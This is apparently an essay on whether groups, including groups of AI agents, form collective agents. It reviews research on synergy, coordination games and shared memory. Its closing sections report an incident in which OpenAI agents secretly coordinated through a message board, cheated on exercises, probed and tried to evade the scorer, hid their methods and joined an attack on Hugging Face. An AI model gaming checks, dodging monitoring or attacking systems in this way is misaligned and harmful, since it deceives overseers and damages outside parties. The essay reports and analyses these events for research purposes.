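Here *V* and *V*′ are the variables in the detailed and simple models, *y* is the intervention, τ translates outcomes and ω translates interventions. The group is a collective agent if the equation holds and the single agent in the simple model behaves rationally.

Their main example is the actor-critic program, a common design in machine learning. The critic's only aim is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part aims at the reward itself.

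Suppose a reward arrives 90% of the time in a good state and 20% of the time in a bad one. Action A leads to the good state 10% of the time and action B 80% of the time. An accurate critic predicts an average reward of 0.27 for A and 0.76 for B, so the actor picks B. If a programmer then swaps the two states' chances of reward, the predictions become 0.83 and 0.34, and the actor switches to A. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all such rewards and probabilities. The actor and critic together therefore have an incentive to steer the world into the state where a reward is more likely, which a standard analysis of either part alone would not reveal. The proof assumes a perfect critic, so the match would only be approximate in a real program, whose critic makes mistakes.

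Members of a group can share a goal without forming a single agent. Suppose two robots must leave a building by the same door. The north door is worth 2 points to each robot, and the south door is worth 1. If both are heading south, neither gains by turning north alone, so they may keep going south. A single agent controlling both robots would always send them north. The pair would pass the test if each robot assumed that the other would adapt to its choice, because both would then go north.

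### Keeping out the rocks

A rock is also an agent if we can assign it any goal. If its utility function assigns 5 to every outcome, then whatever the rock does is the best it could have done. The same method makes anything an agent, and it never leads to a false prediction because it makes no predictions.

Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its strategy differs between at least two situations. A strategy is a complete rule for responding to what the agent observes, so "heat when cold, stop when warm" is one strategy. An ordinary thermostat has a goal in the cybernetic sense, but it fails this requirement because its strategy never changes. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in the cold.

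The requirement excludes rocks but lets in some things it shouldn't. Suppose damp air corrodes a thermostat's wiring, so the thermostat responds differently to cold. Its strategy has changed, and with a constant utility function the new strategy is as good as the old one, so the broken thermostat counts as a non-trivial agent.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, avoid this by asking how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. Suppose a mouse has cheese to its left or right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction based on wanting cheese has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. A utility function that values every outcome equally scores 0, because it predicts left and right equally. Any goal that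 the system's actions can't affect also scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 too, because it is just as unlikely to be doing so by accident. MacDermott and colleagues designed the measure for single agents, but one could apply it to a simplified model that treats a group as a single agent.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group is at most a trivial agent if its members' strategies stay the same whatever happens elsewhere in the game. The proof assumes that every intervention in the simple model has a counterpart in the detailed one, and that the translation between the models is *injective*, meaning that it never merges different situations the group might face. The result holds because a group whose members follow fixed rules also follows a fixed rule.

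The condition about merging matters because a careless summary can make a fixed rule seem to change. Suppose a device turns on a heater in frost and a humidifier in dry air, and someone records both conditions as "bad weather". The device would seem to switch its response to bad weather from heat in winter to moisture in summer, though its rules had stayed the same.

By this result, even the ten wired thermostats are at most a trivial agent. The theorem does not guarantee that adaptive parts will form a non-trivial agent, since the two robots both adapt but may still fail to act as one.

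### Five countries and a thousand voters

A group may act only roughly like one agent, so Jørgensen and colleagues used a simulation to measure how close it comes. They divided 1,000 citizens among five countries. Each citizen gained from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and disliked the world total. They then weakened some citizens' preference for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would emit under three voting systems.

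The simple model treated each country as one agent. A neural network learned from 1,000 examples to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries', and the researchers tested it on 500 new ones. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted no change:

| Voting system | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
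|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

VCG (Vickrey–Clarke–Groves) uses payments to make honest reporting each citizen's best strategy, then chooses the level with the greatest total benefit. Adding the citizens' utility functions gives another function of the same form, so under VCG a country must behave exactly like one large citizen. The median vote is more informative because it doesn't guarantee that result.

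Under the last system, one randomly drawn citizen decides for each country. The one-agent model did worse than the baseline, but this does not quite show that the countries lacked agency. In any single draw, a country acts exactly like one rational agent, the citizen drawn, but its goal can change from one draw to the next. Ngo's random ballot for settling a coalition's values works the same way, so it would presumably score badly too.

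The good scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. In the simple model, a country that emits *q* when the world emits *Q* is maximising its utility if

*q* = α/2 − δ*Q*,

where α represents its taste for pollution and δ its dislike of the world total. The researchers estimated δ separately and let the network choose α. But one can rearrange the equation as α = 2(*q* + δ*Q*), so some value of α will make any level of pollution look rational. A flexible enough network could fit even a perverse voting system that raised pollution whenever citizens wanted less. This is the rock's problem again, in a milder form. The small error under median voting shows mainly that a network can learn how the citizens' preferences determine the outcome.

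A fairer test would change preferences in four countries and check whether the fifth cuts its emissions in proportion to the rise in the world total, as an agent with unchanged preferences should. Jørgensen and colleagues ran simulations of this kind, but used them to estimate δ. Comparing the one-agent model with a network that predicted pollution directly would also help. If the direct network predicted the effects of unfamiliar changes equally well, treating countries as agents would have added nothing.

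### Marbles and droplets

A marble in a bowl is a hard case for *K*. Suppose it rolls down a groove 100 steps long. A blind searcher that starts at the rim and moves up or down with equal probability takes 10,000 steps on average to reach the bottom, so the marble's *K* is 2, almost as high as the amoeba's. But *K* excludes physically impossible moves, and a marble can't roll uphill by itself. If the searcher can only move down too, it also takes 100 steps, and *K* is 0. The marble's score depends on whether gravity counts as part of the problem or part of the marble's solution, which can't be determined from the formula.

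*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) settles the marble's case by using passive physics as the baseline. It scores a system by how far the system raises the probability of rare but valid outcomes above that baseline. Passive physics already takes the marble to the bottom, so the marble does not raise the probability of that outcome.

The causal test also excludes the marble. If the marble's goal is to reach the lowest point, a ridge of clay shows that it doesn't take the best available route. If its goal is only to go downhill, its strategy never changes, so it is a trivial agent.

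Oil droplets that propel themselves are harder to dismiss. Chemists make them by putting an oil containing oleic anhydride into strongly alkaline water. The two react at the droplet's surface, which makes the surface tension uneven and starts a flow that pushes the droplet along. Brancazio and Meyer's *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition* reports that such droplets can follow a gradient of acidity and have found the shortest path through a maze this way. If a random walk through the maze took 10,000 steps and a droplet took 100, the droplet would match the marble's higher score. It wouldn't need a map, because acid spreads from the exit and forms the steepest gradient along the shortest path. But the amoeba also relies on a gradient that it didn't make, so *K* is no basis for treating the two differently.

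Brancazio and Meyer distinguish the bacterium's movement from the droplet's by what it is for. A bacterium that climbs a sugar gradient gets food, whereas the substance that attracts the droplet does nothing to maintain it. They similarly contrast the droplet with a slime mould. Both avoid their own trails, but the slime mould stops avoiding them when it has no fresh ground left to explore. The droplet's avoidance is a side effect of its chemistry and serves no need.

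Matthew Egbert, who studies such systems, is more generous. The reaction runs faster in more alkaline water, and the flow it creates drives the droplet there, so the droplet seeks out conditions that favour its own movement. Brancazio and Meyer reply that any benefit to the droplet is accidental. A faster reaction also uses up the fuel sooner, so the droplet may not benefit at all. An experimenter could offer droplets a choice between more alkaline water and water containing fresh fuel. If nearly exhausted droplets chose the fuel and full ones did not, that would greatly strengthen Egbert's view.

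### Lists that sort themselves

Sorting programs are useful test cases because nothing in them is hidden. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, removed the central program that normally puts a list in order and gave each number its own copy of a rule. In the version based on bubble sort, a number swaps with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. Lists of 100 numbers took 2,449 swaps to sort on average.

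A hundred numbers have about 10<sup>158</sup> possible orders, so a walker that swapped neighbours at random would need roughly that many swaps to sort them. This makes *K* about 155, compared with 21 for the flatworm. A list of five numbers sorted by the same rule scores only about 1.5. But if the blind walker may swap only neighbours that are in the wrong order, *K* is exactly 0 for a list of any length, because every sequence of such swaps sorts the list in the same number of moves.

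Zhang and colleagues were more interested in what happened when some numbers were "frozen" and could no longer start a swap. With one frozen number, the bubble-sort lists still came out in perfect order. With three, they averaged 2.64 errors. This is real robustness with a simple explanation. Either of two neighbours can start a swap, so the working numbers can move a frozen one. Errors arise when two frozen numbers meet in the wrong order, because neither can start the swap.

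The lists also seemed to backtrack on the way to being sorted, as a dog does when it walks away from food to get round a fence. Zhang and colleagues call this delayed gratification. Their score for it in the bubble-sort lists rose from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.37 with three, which they take as a sign that the lists backtrack more when obstructed.

Whether a list backtracks depends on how we measure its progress. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, two of the three neighbouring pairs are in the right order. Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 2, 1, 4, 3, in which only one neighbouring pair is right. By the measure that Zhang and colleagues used, the list has moved away from its goal. But if we count every pair of numbers, not just neighbours, the swap reduces the count of pairs in the wrong order from three to two. Each swap in the bubble-sort version reduces that count by one, with or without frozen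 numbers, so on this measure the list never backtracks, unlike the dog, which does get further from the food.

Zhang and colleagues describe the numbers' rules as "purely open-loop with no feedback", because no number checks whether a swap had the desired effect. This may understate the feedback, since the numbers keep comparing themselves with their neighbours and would re-sort a list that someone disturbed. Each number therefore corrects errors in a modest sense, as a thermostat does, and these local corrections are enough to sort the whole list because a list is in order whenever all its neighbouring pairs are. But the rules never change, so by the theorem about fixed strategies the list does not qualify as a non-trivial agent.

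Most surprisingly, when different numbers in a list followed different rules, numbers with the same rule clustered together during sorting, although no rule depends on which rule a neighbour follows. When Zhang and colleagues mixed bubble sort with selection sort, in which a number moves directly towards a target position, the share of neighbours with the same rule peaked at 72%. It peaked at 65% in a control where the two rules differed only in name. Zhang and colleagues suggest that numbers with the faster rule reach their places first, which seems enough to explain the clustering.

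They also write that such behaviour can "aim for a specific parameter value", meaning a certain degree of clustering. A version of their experiment with repeated values can test this. Once the list is sorted, one could break up a cluster by swapping equal numbers that follow different rules. The list would still be in order, and because no rule moves a number past its equal, the cluster would stay broken up. Clustering therefore happens as the list sorts itself, but the list does not pursue it as a goal.

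## What could bind AI agents into a larger agent

On Levin's account, cells merge into one larger agent because they share memories that don't show which cell they came from, because one cell's stress also stresses its neighbours, and because they survive or die together. AI agents can also share memory, error signals and rewards. But a message between agents usually identifies its sender, and copies of one language model resemble each other before they interact, so it isn't obvious that the same things would bind them.

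### Memory without a sender's name

A message to an AI agent is like a hormone reaching the surface of a cell. The agent can tell that the message came from outside, and can therefore check or ignore it. Pio-Lopez and colleagues list several features that tissues have and swarms lack, including signals that lose any trace of their origin. A file that several agents edit is closer to a shared memory, since the text may not show who wrote which line. But the file has no effect until an agent opens it, and the agent can still treat its contents as someone else's opinion.

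The nearest parallel to a gap junction is a method that passes one agent's internal state to another without turning it into text. As a language model reads, it stores numbers in a *key-value cache*, which it uses to produce each new word. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes a way to join one agent's cache to another's and renumber the entries so that they form one continuous sequence. The second agent then continues as though it had read what the first agent read, much like a cell that receives a neighbour's calcium signal and acquires what Levin calls a false memory.

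*Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) measured how much a transfer of this kind conveys. One copy of a small model read a passage that contained the answer to a question. A second copy read the same passage with the answer blanked out and got 18% of the questions right, compared with 66.5% when it read the full passage. With a small trained adapter and access to the first copy's cache alongside its own, the second copy did as well as if it had read the full passage. It could also draw on a pool of several agents' caches.

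Methods that overwrote the second copy's own cache scored between 0 and 20%. So the methods that worked kept the memories side by side, unlike a gap junction, which mixes them. Overwriting did work for activations, which pass from one layer of the model to the next, but only because the researchers supplied the right place to write them.

Sharing failed in these experiments whenever the two agents ran on models from different families. *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) describes a trained translator meant to solve this problem. Even with a perfect translator, agents would differ from cells, because a current through a gap junction changes both cells, while reading an agent's cache changes only the agent that reads it. According to Deng and colleagues, agents in deployed systems still communicate only in text.

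### Copies of one model

Copies of a model share *weights*, the numbers set during training, much as the cells of a body share a genome. A shared genome isn't enough to bind cells, since a cancer cell has nearly the same genes as its healthy neighbours. Shared weights may do a little more, because they make it much easier to share a cache and could help agents coordinate without messages. For example, if the two robots that had to leave by the same door were copies, each could count on the other to make the same choice. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* mentions that agents dealing with their own copies may call for a different notion of rationality.

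If a thousand copies of an AI model give the same answer, they may all be making the same mistake, and the other 999 answers add almost nothing to the first. Researchers need a measure that distinguishes a group whose members work together from one whose members merely give the same answers.

### Information that no member has

*Synergy* is information about an outcome that several members carry together and none carries singly. A staircase light with a switch at each end is a simple example. If we write each switch's position as 0 or 1, the light is on when the two positions differ, a rule called exclusive-or:

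| Lower switch | Upper switch | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (off) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 (on) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 (on) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (off) |

Suppose all four combinations are equally likely. Someone who sees only one switch can only guess whether the light is on, so each switch alone provides 0 bits of information about the light. Both switches together provide 1 bit, all of which is synergy.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, use a formula that divides the information from two sources into four parts:

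*I*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub>; *Y*) = Red + Un<sub>1</sub> + Un<sub>2</sub> + Syn.

*I* is the total information that the two members, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, carry about the outcome *Y*. Red is the redundant part, which either member could provide alone. Un<sub>1</sub> is the part that only *X*<sub>1</sub> provides, Un<sub>2</sub> is the part that only *X*<sub>2</sub> provides, and Syn is the synergy. For the staircase light, Red, Un<sub>1</sub> and Un<sub>2</sub> are zero. If the two switches always moved together and the light followed them, the total would still be 1 bit, but all of it would be redundant.

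Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers should call a group's behaviour emergent only if the group has synergy about an outcome that matters to its task. Members that are perfect clones, or that always act in step, can't meet this standard because they have nothing to add to one another. Cells that shared everything would fail it too, because they would have what Riedl and Rosas call "integration-as-oneness" but no synergy. Redundancy does let a group lose a member without losing the information, whereas with synergy, someone who can't see one of the switches knows nothing about the light.

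Synergy is hard to measure in practice. The number of terms to calculate grows so fast with group size that a full calculation is unmanageable for six or more members, so researchers usually look at pairs or triples. They also disagree about how to measure redundancy, and the amount of synergy they find depends on which measure they use.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent proposed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten proposals had to add up to a hidden number. The agents couldn't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many of them there were. They all received the same feedback, either "too high" or "too low", and nothing more.

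Agents that think alike do badly at this game. Suppose the hidden number is 137 and all ten agents keep guessing the middle of the remaining range. They guess 25, 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14, and then the total of their guesses alternates between 130 and 140 without reaching 137. To succeed, seven agents would have to guess 14 while three guess 13, although all ten have seen the same feedback.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the control condition, the agents received the rules and advice to start from the middle of the range. In the second, each agent also received a persona, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer living in Berlin. In the third, the agents had personas and were also told to think about what others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement them.

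The groups succeeded about equally often in all three conditions, but their guesses had a different structure. In the table, a *p*-value is the probability of so strong a result if there were no real effect, so small values are evidence of an effect:

| Test | Control | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
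| Group error predicts its next value better than members do singly (*p*) | 1.5 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | 6.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.02 |
| Three agents' guesses predict the next group error (*p*) | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |
| Synergy between pairs, beyond that of simple middle-guessers (*p*) | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Even the control groups showed synergy on the first two tests. On the third, only the agents told to think about others behaved in a way that reliably carried information about where the group was heading. Agents with personas also took on steadier roles, with some consistently guessing lower than others, and telling them to think about others strengthened these roles.

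The feedback in this game closely resembles the shared stress that Shreesha and Levin simulated. Like that stress, it doesn't show its source, so no agent can tell how much of the group's error is its own. But the control groups received the same feedback and didn't settle down, so a shared error signal wasn't enough. It helped to give the agents distinct characters and have them take account of one another. This is nearly the opposite of the "partial erasure of individual identity" by which Levin thinks cells merge.

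Some of the synergy between pairs may not involve coordination. Suppose two agents ignore each other, and each repeats its last choice, high or low, 90% of the time. Each agent's present choice provides about 0.53 bits of information about the pair's next choices, and the two together provide 1.06 bits. The measure of redundancy in Riedl's main analysis would count 0.53 bits as redundant and the remaining 0.53 as synergy, although neither agent influences the other. Riedl subtracts the score of data with the rounds reshuffled, but reshuffling also removes each agent's tendency to repeat its last choice, so the subtraction may not remove this effect.

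The last row of the table addresses this problem by comparing the groups with artificial agents that always guess the middle of the range. For this test, Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two, and only the groups whose agents thought about others passed. When Riedl kept the three levels but corrected only for trends over time, those groups failed and the control and persona groups passed. The comparison with artificial agents is more informative because it removes what agents would do without coordinating, but the case for synergy in the third condition depends heavily on it.

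The third condition's stability also came more from alignment than from synergy, because three agents together predicted the group's error no better than the best pair among them. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (*p* = 0.014). When Riedl used Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, some agents got stuck in endless loops trying to work out what the others would do.

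### How a population settles on a word

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which agents succeed by agreeing, whereas Riedl's agents had to differ. At each step, two agents drawn at random from a population each choose one of two words, such as "her" and "his". Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five encounters, and nobody tells it to bring the whole population into agreement.

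All the agents in a population were copies of one model. Flint and colleagues tested four models and eleven pairs of words. Running thousands of copies would have been very expensive, so they measured how likely each model was to choose each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories. They then simulated populations of agents that followed these probabilities.

In populations of 24, the result often differed from what single agents preferred at the start. Sometimes the population exaggerated a preference, developed one that single agents didn't have, or even reversed theirs. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendency when choosing between "her" and "his", but populations of two models settled on "her" and populations of the other two settled on "his".

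Larger populations were more predictable. When copies of GPT-4o had to choose between "White" and "African", 59.9% of groups of three settled on "African", compared with 72.0% of groups of 10, 98.1% of groups of 100 and practically 100% of groups of 1,000. A few chance matches early on can make either word win in a small group, but chance averages out as the group grows. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Large Llama populations, however, failed to agree on two of the word pairs.

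Flint and colleagues call this "collective misalignment", meaning that the group's choice doesn't match its members' initial preferences, not that it conflicts with human values. Their setup was also quite simple, since any agent could meet any other and no population mixed different models. Even so, the results about interaction are strong, because testing one agent wouldn't have revealed what a thousand would do, even though the agents resembled each other from the start.

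Such a population is integrated in the sense of oneness, because once it has agreed, an observer who knows one member's word knows everyone else's. This doesn't mean it has a goal. The population would probably return to its word if an experimenter changed a few agents' memories after a stable agreement, but a ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom when pushed. Each simulated agent also followed a fixed table of probabilities, so the theorem about fixed strategies in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* implies that the population is at most a trivial agent.

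### Shared canvases and message boards

Termites coordinate partly through what they build, since one insect's work changes what the next one does. AI agents can also leave traces for one another, in shared files or code. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) reports a test with 25 agents that each controlled a square of 20 by 20 pixels on a shared canvas. Every agent could see the whole canvas as it changed and was instructed to do something together with the others. When people play this game, shared shapes gradually appear. The agents each produced elaborate pictures with sophisticated explanations, but the canvas as a whole remained a jumble. Seeing the whole is evidently not enough to bind agents into a larger one, and the ten wired thermostats also had a set point to compare the whole with.

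A much larger population did no better. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for group intelligence on Moltbook, a social network with over two million AI agents. They planted agents that posted 2,158 very hard exam questions. Of these posts, 98.4% received no comments, and the discussions reached the right answer to only 0.14% of the questions. Two models that commonly run Moltbook's agents scored 7.0% and 15.7% answering alone.

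Those figures mostly reflect questions that drew no comments. The 35 questions that did draw comments are better evidence about discussion, though the sample is small. At least one comment was right for 11.4% of these questions, but the discussion as a whole was right for only 8.6%, and the two models alone scored 14.3% and 20.0%. Discussion therefore seems not to have improved accuracy.

Li and colleagues also tried easier tasks. They posted 103 simple arithmetic problems and scattered the necessary facts among several comments. Nobody else replied to 93 of them, but 11 of the 12 comments that attempted a solution were correct. In another 50 posts, an agent only had to read the last number and write the next one in the sequence. These posts got 17 replies, and 6 were right.

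This is good evidence that a large number of agents doesn't produce group intelligence by itself, but weaker evidence about what such agents could do together, because they were neither required to answer nor rewarded for it. Agents with a task can behave very differently, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they used a message board during a break-in. Group size mattered a great deal in the word game, where every agent had to respond to its partner.

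A group may outperform a single agent only because it uses more computing. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes dividing the group's performance by that of one agent with the same total computing budget. If ten agents solve 60 problems and one agent with ten times the usual budget solves 75, the ratio is 0.8, so the single agent made better use of the computing. A ratio above 1 would show that collaboration helps, though a group could achieve that just by dividing up the work sensibly.

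### A common fate

The cells of a body mostly live or die together. Training AI agents on a joint reward would bring them closer to a common fate, because the result would change how they behave later. Neither Riedl nor Flint and colleagues did this. In the word game, the points were only text in a prompt, and nothing happened to an agent that lost them.

Joint rewards make it hard to tell which agent's actions helped, a well-known problem that machine-learning researchers call credit assignment. In Pio-Lopez and colleagues' simulated tissue, a cell had little information about whether its own actions had helped. Joint rewards can also give agents an incentive to slack. If ten agents share a reward equally, and one gives up 1 unit to check its work, raising the team's reward by 5, the team gains 4 overall but the agent gets back only 0.5 of the unit it gave up. Rewarding every agent for the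 team's total, minus what all the agents gave up, would remove this incentive, but each agent's own contribution would still be hard to identify.

Levin thinks coupled cells can't cheat one another like this. An AI agent is less tied to its group than a cell is, because its developers can copy it, pause it or move it to another team, while a liver cell has no comparable way to continue outside the liver.

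### Asking the members

Researchers can question AI agents, whereas biologists have to infer what binds cells from experiments. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, July 2026) proposes that groups of language-model agents could be a new experimental material for artificial life, the field that studies lifelike behaviour by building systems that show it. The paper calls such a group an *agentic substrate*. Each agent has a lasting memory, can use and add to a shared stock of tools, and can act unprompted or decline a request. The agents communicate in ordinary language and share a persistent environment.

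Najarro and colleagues compare these agents to cells, which are complicated inside but which biologists can treat as simple units when studying the whole organism. They list six ways to study the agents: observing an agent's behaviour, finding which inputs caused an output, extracting concepts from its internal activity, tracing its circuits, questioning it, and reading the traces it leaves. Researchers can also edit a memory file and rerun the same episode, which nobody can do with a salamander regrowing its leg. This would be a good way to study binding, because they could delete the file that the agents share and see which joint behaviour disappears.

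Channels that agents share can spread mistakes as well as knowledge. Najarro and colleagues describe an experiment in which six agents with chat, email and lasting memory files passed unsafe instructions to one another. They also warn that an agent's account of itself may be false or incomplete, so researchers should check it against other evidence.

Questioning agents is a better way to learn about their own goals than about the group's, because even an honest agent might know nothing about the group. If a scout bee could talk, it still couldn't tell us that the swarm was divided between two sites. An agent in the word game could truthfully explain that it had copied its recent partners and still not know that the population was about to reverse its members' original preference.

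### Integration without a goal

The best evidence for integration comes from repeated interaction, which led Flint and colleagues' populations to agree on a word even when single agents had no preference. Instructing agents with distinct personas to take account of one another probably produces integration too, though the evidence comes mainly from one guessing game. Cache sharing can give one agent another's memory, but Deng and colleagues tested it by asking for facts rather than by giving a group a goal. Shared weights make agents alike, and neither a shared canvas nor a very large population was enough to make them work together.

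A system can be highly integrated without having a goal. The staircase light has as much synergy as two switches can have, but it has no set point and corrects nothing. Riedl's groups come closer to having a goal, because they reduced an error that no agent could have measured alone. But that goal existed before the agents interacted, since the hidden number was in the game's program and every agent had instructions in its prompt to help the group reach it.

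An experimenter could test how firmly such a group holds its goal by forcing one agent to guess 0 in every round. The other nine would then have to make up the difference to reach 137, for example with seven guesses of 15 and two of 16. If they did, the group would be reaching the same goal by different means. The agents would show that they had formed a goal of their own only if the group kept returning to an outcome that appeared in no agent's instructions, and found another way there when the experimenter blocked the first.

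## When would an AI collective have goals of its own?

Lyon and the theorists of organisational closure would deny that any AI collective has goals of its own, because people build the machines, power them and replace their parts. Friston's account hardly distinguishes between collectives, since one can draw a Markov blanket around almost any set of computers. On other views, the answer depends on how the group behaves. Levin would ask whether it corrects errors that no member could correct alone, Jørgensen and colleagues whether it responds to changes as one rational agent would, and Okasha whether its parts serve a single purpose.

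### Copies that never communicate

Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one model, each answering letters for a different hospital, with no contact between them. If ten copies break down, the other 990 carry on as before and letters pile up at ten hospitals. The copies are an aggregate, like the ten separate thermostats. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) make much the same point in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* about commercial chatbots, which serve billions of people but have no influence on one another over time.

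Copies can still look coordinated, and be dangerous, without being a collective agent. If all thousand read the same misleading web page, they may all start making the same mistake at the same time, just as people on a street all open their umbrellas when it rains. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a shared environment could make many copies misbehave at once, for example if they all work on one company's code. Copies might even coordinate without messages, like the two robots at the door, but they couldn't make up for a breakdown they couldn't detect.

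### A team run by a planner

In many AI systems, one agent plans a job and others carry out the steps. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport explains that an agent that works for a long time accumulates so much text that its model's output can become confused. The program therefore gives each step to a fresh agent, along with only the information that agent needs. Newport sees such a team as mostly a way of managing prompts.

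The team does correct errors, though. If one worker's code fails, the planner can give the job to another. The team also has unity of purpose, and a model that treated it as a single agent would probably predict its behavior well. Lee, Bu and colleagues call this kind of coding team the smallest unit of independent action, because its members have no objectives of their own.

It's less clear that the team's goal is new. Levin and Resnik require a larger agent to have goals that differ in scale or kind from those of its parts, but the planner had the whole goal in its prompt from the start. An experimenter could check this by changing one instruction at a time. If a worker is told to use the wrong programming language, the planner should notice and have the work redone. If the planner is told to use that language, the whole team should switch to it. The planner's prompt therefore sets the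 team's goal as a dial sets a thermostat's target temperature, and critics can say that the goal is the planner's and that it uses the workers to achieve it.

A group could also adopt an aim that appears in nobody's prompt. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, think that advanced AI agents could form "group agents", such as fully automated corporations, with beliefs and motives distinct from their members'. They cite the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who are known for studying how a group's judgements can come apart from those of its members. Suppose three agents run a firm that launches a product only if it is safe, legal and profitable, and the firm decides each condition by majority vote:

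| | Safe? | Legal? | Profitable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Firm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every agent would reject the launch, but each condition passes by two votes to one, so the firm goes ahead. So far the firm has only made a judgement. If it kept working towards the launch and found another supplier when the first one dropped out, it would have a goal, in the cybernetic sense, that none of its members would have chosen. The markets and votes in Ngo's coalitional agency might produce similar results.

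Genewein and colleagues expect that such groups could coordinate through market prices or through central control, since an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. They leave open whether very similar agents would gain much by working together, because human groups benefit from members with different specialities.

### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity exercises and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which three outside researchers carried out at OpenAI's offices. By 13 July these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and many agents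 looked for ways to disguise how they had got their answers.

Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours they found a way to cheat, but they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would reject the answers they got by cheating. They therefore spent much of their joint work learning how the scorer worked.

The agents divided the work among themselves. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a later agent that had the same exercise and a larger budget. This second agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often delegated in turn. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with the second agent. Agents also named owners for shared files and used the words HOLD and VETO to stop one another's plans.

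Some agents ended their own runs to inform the others. An agent stopped running once it submitted an answer, so it couldn't learn how the scorer worked. Several submitted anyway after arranging for a report to reach the board, and others tried experiments that were likely to ruin their own exercise. Recruiters sought volunteers, often among agents with little budget left, and sometimes pressured them. One volunteer hesitated to give up its remaining budget, but reasoned that going ahead was fairer.

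Other agents held back. One judged the attack malicious and did not join. Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request data, and dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it as manipulative. The agent that first proposed sending back reports on the scorer cancelled its attempt minutes before submitting, because it thought the risk to its exercise outweighed the likely benefit. Vetoes did not always work, and one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before it went ahead.

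METR had AI agents classify the motives in the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at the peak of recruitment. Most had several motives. Information about the scorer or access to it was a motive for 97, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

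These figures are uncertain. The investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents. Those agents made mistakes, and METR warns that they may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. The investigators didn't have time to check the classification of motives carefully. They couldn't query the main model, and the agreed scope excluded its training and anything after 13 July. OpenAI also redacted some details. METR's data covers only agents that used the message board, so it is weak evidence about the thousands that did not. Newport adds that recorded reasoning is poor evidence of motive, because the reasons in it are sometimes plausible but unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

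### Two readings of the incident

On one reading, the group had a goal that outweighed its members' own success. Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own exercises. METR noticed no free-riding, and agents rarely traded favours. Rao argues that if one treats the swarm as the relevant unit, messages between agents look like its internal state. The scale-free view would describe a message board the same way.

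But the agents didn't merge the way Levin thinks cells do. They used names, and after one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 of them adopted digital signatures. Like scout bees, they coordinated while keeping track of who had said what.

The other reading is that similar agents, given similar exercises, each did what their shared training disposed them to do. About 95% of them ran on the same model. OpenAI trained that model "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration", according to its report, as quoted by CyberScoop. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as a by-product of their attempts to solve the exercises. Anderson reports that the company also thinks training agents to work under a planner made them more willing to defer to other agents. An agent trained this way might well follow instructions it found on a message board.

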